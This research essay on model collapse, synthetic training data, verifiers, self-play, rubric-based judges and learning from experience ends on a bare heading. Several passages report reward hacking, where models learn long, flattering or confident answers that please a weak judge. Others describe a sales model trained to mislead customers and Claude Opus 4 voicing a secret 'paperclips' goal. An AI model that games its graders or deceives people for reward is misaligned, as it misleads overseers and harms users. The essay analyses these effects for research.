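Draw 100 numbers at random from a bell curve with a variance of 1. Fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, and repeat. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, x̄:

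v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so v is on average too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With 100 numbers, that is a loss of 1%. The next round starts from the narrower curve and loses another 1%, so the expected variance after t rounds is:

E[v_t] = (1 − 1/n)^t

After 100 rounds this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The centre of the curve also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the same period.

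Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance stops it from shrinking on average, but a typical run still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a percentage fall outweighs an equal percentage rise. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, the variance in a typical run is about 36% of its starting value, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average across runs unchanged.

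Rare items can disappear when each model trains only on the previous model's output. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 500 has about a 14% chance of never appearing in a sample of 1,000. If it doesn't appear and the next model gives it a probability of zero, no later model can recover it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, brought this problem to wide attention. They distinguish early model collapse, in which rare events disappear, from late model collapse, in which the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They also proved that if a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples drawn from the previous fit, its variance eventually falls to zero, even when each fit uses the unbiased estimate of variance.

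Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. The researchers first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, which improved its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had it continue every 64-token passage in the training set, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Later generations did worse on real text, though they kept some of what the first had learned. They increasingly wrote text that the first model would have been very likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round, performance fell only slightly.

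### Replacing data and accumulating it

Developers do not have to throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with adding new synthetic data to everything already there. For a sequence of simple linear models, they could calculate the expected error after t rounds exactly:

Replace: c × t

Accumulate: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < c × π²/6

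If the first model, trained on real data, has a squared error of c, the error after 100 rounds is 100c when each round's data replace the earlier data and 1.63c when they accumulate. The error grows less with accumulation because the data from round i make up only 1/i of the set, so their noise adds only c/i² to the squared error.

The same thing happens to the bell curve. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, showed that if the old numbers stay, the expected variance falls by 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. With 100 numbers a round it settles at about 98.4%, even though the share of real data keeps falling towards zero. In general, the limit is:

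sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained on simple children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. A fully synthetic training set that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, so the set's size doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting set but doesn't show that the set has to come from people.

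Even with accumulation, error rose slowly in an experiment with images of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. Accumulation also takes more computation each round, because the dataset keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues instead trained each model on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Error rose further than with full accumulation, but usually levelled off.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the work on accumulation, because a model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with the same amount of new human data.

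### Filtering with a verifier

Another remedy is to discard bad synthetic examples. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting examples with a verifier can prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed what happens when this process is repeated many times with an imperfect verifier.

In their analysis, a model estimates some unknown quantities from real data and uses its estimate to generate new examples. A verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model fits a new estimate to those it accepts. The verifier never reveals its own best estimate, θ_c, but it accepts examples that are roughly consistent with it. Each round therefore pulls the model's estimate, θ_k, towards θ_c:

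E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

Here ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 14 moves to 12.5, then 11.75, and eventually settles at 11, so its error falls from 4 to 1. A model that starts at 9 reaches the true value after one round but then moves past it to 10.5 and 10.75, so its error falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back toward 1. With a stricter verifier, the model approaches 11 faster but still settles there.

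Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images for each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, its images deteriorated badly. But the verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images, so its choices gave the generator information from human data that the generator had never seen. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

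### When a model can learn from its own judgement

A model can sometimes act as its own verifier, because checking an answer may be easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but multiplying 89 by 97 confirms an answer at once. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this difference the generation–verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive gap as:

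accuracy of the answer selected from several attempts > accuracy of a single attempt

A model can improve by training on the answers it selects if they are better, on average, than its first attempts. Its attempts must also vary, since a model that always writes its single most likely answer has nothing to choose between. As training succeeds, the gap between first attempts and selected answers closes unless the model also gets better at judging answers. Researchers call this kind of training sharpening, because it concentrates probability on answers that the model could already produce and already rated highly.

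Chen and colleagues report that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Self-correction is more useful for explicit requirements that are easy to check, such as a word limit. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation with nine language models, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved accuracy less, and made the translations more like the reviser's usual writing.

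### Majority voting as a reward

The simplest way for a model to judge its own answers is to take the most common one. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. The majority of five attempts is then right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Mistakes do less harm when they are spread over different answers, because a correct answer that appears in 30% of attempts still wins if no wrong answer appears in more than 10%.

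Rewarding each attempt for agreeing with the others strengthens whichever answer is already in front. As a simplified example, suppose each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by its current share of the attempts, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

| Round | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
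| 3 | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 98% if A is right, but falls from 30% to 2% if B is right. The reward rises the same way in both cases.

This explains how Qwen2.5-Math could gain almost as much from its own most common answers as from correct ones in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Those answers must often have been right, or at least reached by methods worth repeating. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 analysis by Bingxiang He and colleagues, which similarly concluded that rewards from the model itself work only when its confidence before training matches correctness.

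### The data-gate experiment

In self-play, the model's output also determines which questions it practises on. Pu and colleagues tested whether it matters more to check the questions or to reward the right answers. They used Qwen3-4B-Base as both the proposer and the solver. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the output, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. They trained both roles with GRPO.

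A data gate controlled which questions entered the training pool. When it was on, a program had to run without errors and give the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero. Without the gate, every response in a readable format entered the pool.

The solver had one of two rewards. A grounded reward paid 1 for matching the program's real output and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward ignored the real output and paid according to agreement among 16 attempts:

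R = (number of attempts that gave this answer) / 16

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight new attempts, so harder questions always increased it. An attempt succeeded in the grounded version if its answer matched the real output, and in the intrinsic version if it matched the output the proposer had generated with the question.

The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations, omitting the one with an intrinsic proposer, a grounded solver and the gate on. They repeated these seven on a second task that used a small artificial language. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on code and 0.53 on the second task.

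| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Code | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

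Accuracy on code rose to between 0.67 and 0.71 with the gate on, even when neither role's reward used the real output. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward. Related tests of predicting inputs and writing code showed the same pattern.

The gate ensures that each question has an answer, though it does not give that answer to the solver. This is still an outside check, because the computer has to run the program. The intrinsic reward also depends on the model's most common answers usually being right. This is possible even with an initial accuracy of 0.14, since the wrong answers may have differed from one another.

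Without the gate, solvers trained with the intrinsic reward learned to give the same answer across attempts, even when it was wrong. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to 1 and their real accuracy was close to 0. Once all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, GRPO's update is zero and the solver cannot recover.

Solvers with the grounded reward failed for a different reason. The pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how the computer displayed decimals. The correct answer for such a program can change from one run to the next, so the reward no longer measured whether the solver had understood the code.

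### What the artificial language showed

The artificial language has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The language was not in the model's pretraining data.

Without the gate, accuracy still fell to 0.38 and 0.18 for solvers with the intrinsic reward, while solvers with the grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy. This supports the view that the code runs failed in two separate ways, since removing ambiguous output prevented only one of them. It also limits the claim that the gate matters more than the reward, because the choice of reward decides whether training collapses when the environment guarantees clear questions.

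The improvements with the gate on are less certain here than on code. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the best result was only 0.10 above the starting point.

### Why access to the truth sped up the collapse

When the gate was removed on code tasks, solvers with the intrinsic reward collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think that checking against real outputs led the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs on which the solver could quickly reach agreement, while the solver's own reward did not require the shared answer to be correct. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards worked well.

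The evidence for this explanation is limited. According to the paper, agreement is also easiest on ambiguous programs, which suggests that clean programs would slow the collapse. In the artificial language, the solver with the grounded proposer finished with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18. The experiment does show that giving the correct answers to only one of the two roles is not enough to protect the other.

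### What happened as the gate leaked

The researchers then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through, using intrinsic rewards for both roles. Letting 5% through raised the gap in training between the solver's reward and its real accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, but lowered test accuracy only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

This collapse did not show up in the average score on a broader test covering other kinds of task. At a 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. Developers who watch only a broad average could therefore miss the complete loss of the skill they are training. Comparing the reward with real accuracy on a sample of training questions would have revealed the problem much earlier.

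Delaying the leak did not help. One run trained for 150 steps with no leak and then with a 5% leak. By step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run with no leak. This is puzzling because a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm, so results may vary considerably between runs.

Errors do more damage in self-play than in training on fixed questions, because in self-play a bad question also changes what the proposer writes next. With fixed questions, a model can tolerate a verifier that is wrong up to 15% of the time, according to a study that Pu and colleagues cite.

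Even a perfect gate could not keep the model improving, because it can only reject bad questions, not produce new ones. Learning was fast for the first 160 steps, slowed as the model reused old questions, and stopped after about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool.

### Questions that repeat the same skills

R-Zero, a 2025 system for mathematics, shows this shortage of new questions more clearly. Its questions are in ordinary language, so a computer cannot simply run them to find the answers. The solver's most common answer serves as the label. The proposer earns the most when half of the solver's attempts agree:

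R = min(s, 1 − s) − repetition penalty

Here s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The penalty compares the wording of questions within the current batch.

*R-Diverse* reports that R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but the score fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Over the same five rounds, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording kept falling, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied. The measure misses repetition when the wording changes. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about the wheels of different vehicles, but the same pair of equations solves both.

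R-Diverse converts each question into a short program that solves it, which removes most of the wording. It then penalises programs that resemble those from any earlier round and mixes some old questions into the solver's practice. This raised the score to 52.6 after five rounds. The score was 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. R-Diverse also used majority-vote labels, so wrong labels alone probably do not explain R-Zero's decline. However, 53% of R-Diverse's questions in the last round repeated earlier ones.

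Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, calls the narrowing of self-set questions curriculum collapse. Mishra's system, Prism, sorts questions into 128 groups by meaning and pays the proposer more for groups it has seldom visited:

R = difficulty score × (1 + 5e^(−visits / average visits))

A question in an unvisited group therefore earns about twice the reward of an equally suitable question in a group with an average number of visits. Prism beat five other self-play systems on six of seven mathematics benchmarks, with a 4.0-point lead over R-Zero on one competition set. But the 128 groups come from about 12,500 human-written problems, so people still supplied the range of topics. Prism can spread its questions more evenly across those groups, but it has no groups for kinds of mathematics that the original problems left out.

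### When synthetic data adds information

The update rule for imitation shows why a model cannot learn anything new from an unselected sample of its own output. If it writes each output a with probability π(a), the average change from imitating those outputs is proportional to:

Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the changes cancel out. Only sampling error is left, and that is what narrowed the bell curve. Selecting or rewarding outputs changes the sum to:

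Σ π(a) R(a) ∇ log π(a)

Anything the model learns on average must now come through R. The model can learn how programs behave if R depends on running them, and it can learn about real images if R comes from a verifier trained on them. If R is a vote among the model's own answers, the model can learn only to favour the answers it already gives most often. This can still be useful if the vote combines knowledge that a single attempt misses, as when AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search.

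Unfiltered synthetic data sometimes helps a model other than the one that generated it, especially when real data is scarce. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B on mixtures of real and synthetic answers. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones reduced the error on real data. With more real examples, synthetic ones almost always hurt, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did. The model that generated the synthetic answers had trained on the same real collection, so it could pass on information from examples missing from the small mixtures.

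*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked better than training on unfiltered synthetic data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written set. This is plausible because human data also contains mistakes, and a generator can keep producing candidates until enough of them pass verification.

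An outside check has to contain information the model lacks, and its errors have to be small enough that the model doesn't learn them. Both conditions are hard to meet when no program or proof checker can settle the answer. If one language model approves another's essays, repeated training will pull the writer towards the judge's preferences and mistakes, and possibly its values.

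## Open-ended work: judges, rubrics and results in the world

A program can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether an essay is good, a patient got sound advice or a manager made the right decision. Most scientific questions also have no automatic check until someone runs an experiment. A model can practise such work only with a substitute for an automatic check. Developers can score answers against a written rubric, train a judge on people's preferences, turn open-ended questions into checkable ones, or wait for results in the world.

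### Scoring answers with a rubric

A rubric splits one hard judgement into several easier ones. For a question about a persistent headache, it might give a weight of 5 to listing the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 to asking about current medicines, and −2 to recommending more than the maximum dose of a painkiller. A language model decides whether each description fits the answer. The reward is:

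R = (weights of good points present + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (total size of all weights)

An answer that lists the symptoms, forgets the medicines and avoids the overdose earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models reviewed the judge's decisions. The last column below shows how many of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

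| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% |

The weak judge looked usable before training, but by the end most of what the model was learning from it was wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

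Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of cases, the judge accepted an answer that contained only one of the two things the criterion required. Judges also gave credit to answers that merely implied a required claim or were on roughly the right topic.

A better judge does not fix a bad rubric. Even with the strong judge, models that graded by the rubric rated the trained model's answers above the untrained model's, while models that graded without it did the reverse. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. None of these rubrics had negative weights, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this encouraged long answers with more claims to get wrong, but their evidence for the cause is correlational.

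### Why training finds a judge's weaknesses

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging over many attempts reduces the noise in a judge's scores but not the bias. A judge may give higher scores to long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be correct. If correcting a mistake and adding a confident last sentence both raise the score by 0.1, training reinforces them equally, but the confident sentence is much easier to learn.

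A developer who can't measure true quality can still look for signs that a model is learning to please its judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger model from another company. If the training judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the model being trained is probably learning to please the training judge. A judge that was always too generous by the same amount would give higher scores throughout, but that wouldn't make the two sets of scores move in opposite directions. The paper's remedy is to hide a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn the quirks of any one version. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

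### Judges trained on preferences

A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. It can learn qualities that nobody has managed to write down. However, *RubricArmor* cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues which found that optimising against a learned reward model eventually lowers the score from a more trusted one.

Judges can also be biased from the start. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that ready-made judges, and even rubrics generated for the purpose, consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent model text. A model trained on those scores would become a worse writer. The researchers responded by training a reward that recognises expert writing, which again requires human data.

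### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Another option is for a model to practise only on tasks that are easy to check, in the hope that it also improves at others. General-Reasoner, a 2025 project, extended this practice to more subjects by turning knowledge from them into questions with short answers. An essay question about why the Roman Republic fell might become a question about the year Caesar crossed the Rubicon. A computer can check the year, but the reward then doesn't depend on how well the model explains the fall.

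In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how far such practice carries over by varying the questions and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts in each run, with rewards based either on checking the final answer or on scores from a reward model that was not given the correct answer. AlpacaEval measures how often another language model prefers the trained model's reply to a reference reply, after correcting for length.

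| Practice prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
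| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practising maths raised the conversation score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but the improvement then levelled off. General-Reasoner's own model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3%. The score reached 61.2% only with both open-ended prompts and a reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 35.6% after maths practice and 63.6% after chat practice.

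In the other direction, practice on chat prompts improved maths and code almost as much as practice on maths did. This is less surprising given that Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models get better at maths even with random rewards. Yin and colleagues report that the asymmetry also holds in other model families.

No people rated the conversations. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but kept the same order, with 21.9% for chat practice and 8.9% for maths practice. The order is therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but language models may share biases that people don't have. The experiment tested only single replies from small models without extended reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a much stronger model would transfer more from maths practice to tasks such as running a project.

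In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They have begun testing agents on long, messy projects, including open-ended AI research, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This is good evidence of a gap in late 2026, but showing that the gap is growing will take repeated tests, which they plan to run. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, practice on checkable tasks gave most of its benefit to open-ended work early, and further practice added little. This suggests one way the gap could grow even while both kinds of performance improve.

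### The case for learning from experience

All these substitutes score work before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this limits what a model can learn. An expert who rates proposed experiments can reward only ideas they already find promising. If a model had learned physics from the best human opinion of 1,000 years ago, it would have explained events in religious terms, and agreeing more closely with its teachers would not have corrected it. People replaced such theories by making predictions and checking them against the world.

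Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions, through what they call grounded rewards. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, a tutor from exam results, and a materials-design agent from the measured strength of its materials. People can still provide the signal, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted, but an expert who only reads the recipe is guessing at the consequence.

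Such an agent would act through the same channels as a person or a program. It could run code, operate a telescope or control a laboratory robot, and so try things that no one had written about. It would also learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation. A language tutor could then accept a difficult month for a student who would become fluent a year later as a result, which is impossible for a system that aims only to please the user with its next reply.

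Silver and Sutton's central argument is that a fixed collection of data, whether human or synthetic, loses its value as the learner masters it, while experience changes as the learner improves. A better agent reaches situations that a worse one never would, as each new version of AlphaGo Zero did. The world also provides far more measurements than any team of raters could, including costs, error rates and crop yields.

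Someone must still decide which measurements matter, and Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the choice. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post sympathetic to their approach, objects that it neglects learning from other people through language, which is one of the main ways people learn.

### What it costs to learn from results

A Lean proof needs one check, but a result in the world usually needs many. Suppose half of patients recover with the standard treatment, and an agent wants to know whether a new one is better. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of patients needed in each group is then about:

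n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two recovery rates. If the new treatment raises recovery from 50% to 60%, the trial needs about 385 patients in each group. If it raises recovery only to 55%, the trial needs about 1,560 in each group. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, and most improvements in medicine, teaching and management are small.

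Results can also take years, whereas AlphaGo Zero finished millions of games in three days. Researchers can run many drug trials at once, but they have to wait to see whether patients recover before using the results to design the next round. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this and suggest it could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but want research into making them faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations.

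A final result also carries little information. Success or failure provides at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits if the probability of success is 1%, however many decisions led up to it. Silver and Sutton's agents would learn from more than the reward, because they would build a model of the world that predicts the effects of each action and could correct it with every observation. An accurate prediction would also let an agent reject a dangerous action without trying it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may injure a patient or bankrupt a business, and no one can undo that harm by starting over, as they could in a game.

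Even a sound measurement can be a poor reward. An AI Spanish tutor rewarded for its students' exam results may learn to teach exam technique instead of the language. This is also reward hacking, with exam results as the verifier.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue these ideas. Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, the largest first funding round in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company will train on Google's cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

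Ineffable Intelligence wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own actions, without pretraining or human examples. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce an investment by their firm, Sequoia Capital, and cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence that this can work. But AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, and every game of Go had a clear winner. Three of Ineffable's new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, which relied heavily on human games. Huang and Lin also expect that a superlearner could rediscover language. It might well invent a language, but it would not be a human language.

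Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" when he announced the lab. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

Current networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. A National University of Singapore report on a talk there quotes Sutton as saying that most existing RL algorithms still can't learn continually. He considers the forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But learning for years would be a much harder test than any game in which RL has succeeded.

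### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

Sutton calls the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake". The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …* reports the reasons he gave in August 2026. He argues that the world is always far more complex than any agent or simulator, which he calls the big world hypothesis, so a simulator leaves out most of it, especially other people's minds. He also argues that someone has to choose what data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that learning from experience was meant to replace.

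The same objection applies to Silver's company. Huang and Lin describe the superlearner as learning in "a world built to teach it", and FastAIJobs lists an opening at the company for a *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. A simulator avoids the delay and danger of real trials, but it can teach an agent only what its designers built into it or what follows from that. This is enough for Go, and may be enough for much of mathematics and physics. But a simulated customer or patient is only as realistic as the human data used to build it.

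Developers have adopted synthetic data anyway. The Next Web reports that Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and that Nvidia has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion tokens. Sutton's objection is weakest in maths and code, where answers can be checked.

### Human text as a starting point

Many researchers agree that models should learn from experience but see no reason to discard human text first. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) compares pretraining to fossil fuels, which powered the economies that later built solar panels. On this view, imitation gives a model a good enough prior for RL to work, and the model can then surpass the people it imitated. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes language models as ghosts distilled from human writing rather than animals raised by experience, and considers them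 a legitimate path to intelligence.

Results so far support this view for open-ended work. Every system in Yin and colleagues' comparison began with pretraining, as did AlphaProof. Without a prior, an agent in the real world would face StarCraft's exploration problem with slower and more dangerous attempts. This argument is about how slow and dangerous learning would be. It doesn't show that a learner without human text must fail, or that a prior from human text never keeps a model from better ideas.

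### What developers still need from people

Developers now need fewer worked answers in areas where a model can practise. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), experts instead built 1,700 tasks for Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model that was already good at programming. In 1,000 tasks, the model had to change a real software project, and hidden tests checked the change. In the other 700, it had to produce something in a working computer environment, and experts had written hidden checks for the result. The model trained by RL alone, without imitating demonstrations.

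The model's scores rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside benchmarks. On one, where the tasks involve writing software that takes hours to build, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Those are large gains from 1,700 tasks, but all the benchmarks test coding, so they don't measure improvement on essays or advice.

In open-ended work, people mainly supply standards. They write and correct rubrics, compare answers for reward models, and provide examples of expert work. Some of these examples now train the judge instead of the model that writes the answers. AI companies also still want ordinary human text. The Next Web reports that they have been buying second-hand books and cutting them up to get text from before 2022, when machine-written text was rarer.

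These cases suggest that human data is shifting from answers towards tasks and standards, but we can't tell from them whether developers are spending more or less on it overall. A model can get a lot of practice from a good task, but standards go out of date sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a rubric written before training can miss faults that appear only as the model changes, so someone has to keep reading the answers and revising the rubric.

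## How human data shapes a model's values, and how later training changes them

A Go program that misjudges a position tends to lose, and the loss corrects its judgement. Practice does not correct a harmful aim in this way, because a model can achieve that aim and still receive full reward. Language models therefore depend on people for their values even where they no longer need worked answers from them. Those values come first from human text and then from training in how to behave, and later practice can change them unintentionally.

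### Checking results and checking aims

Suppose a company trains a model to sell phone contracts, with a reward of 1 for each sale. The sales record accurately measures results, but it contains nothing about whether the model should mislead customers. The company could add a check for misleading claims, but someone would first have to decide that honesty is worth some lost sales and then define what counts as misleading.

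The Diplomacy agents' formula, π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ), also shows what happens to behaviour that the reward leaves out. Here τ is the model before sales training, and Q(a) is the chance that approach a leads to a sale. Suppose the model at first misleads customers in 10% of conversations, honest conversations lead to a sale half the time, and λ is 0.1.

| Sales rate when misleading | Misleading conversations after training |
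|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 45% |

The model becomes more or less honest depending only on whether honesty increases or reduces sales. If it does neither, the model keeps its initial habits, which it learned largely from human data.

Pretraining teaches a model a lot about human values, because people's values affect what they write, but the model may or may not act on those values. Knowing more about them would not solve this problem, because a model also needs that knowledge to mislead people well, just as a con artist has to know what people would consider a fair offer.

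### The characters in human text

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), offers an account of where an AI assistant's character comes from. In the paper's example, a story has Linda ask a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To predict the next sentence, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining on a vast number of such texts teaches the model to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training on conversations between a user and an assistant selects one of these personas and refines it.

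Some of the evidence comes from models that act on descriptions alone. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Models can learn bad characters in the same way. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged that goal, so the model probably learned it from pretraining text.

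Personas can't be the only source of goal-directed behaviour in AI, because AlphaZero learned to pursue wins without training on any human text. Marks and colleagues accept this, and think that much more RL could give language models aims that belong to no persona. They found their persona-based account no less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but this is an informal impression, and they work with one company's models.

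### Adding better examples to pretraining

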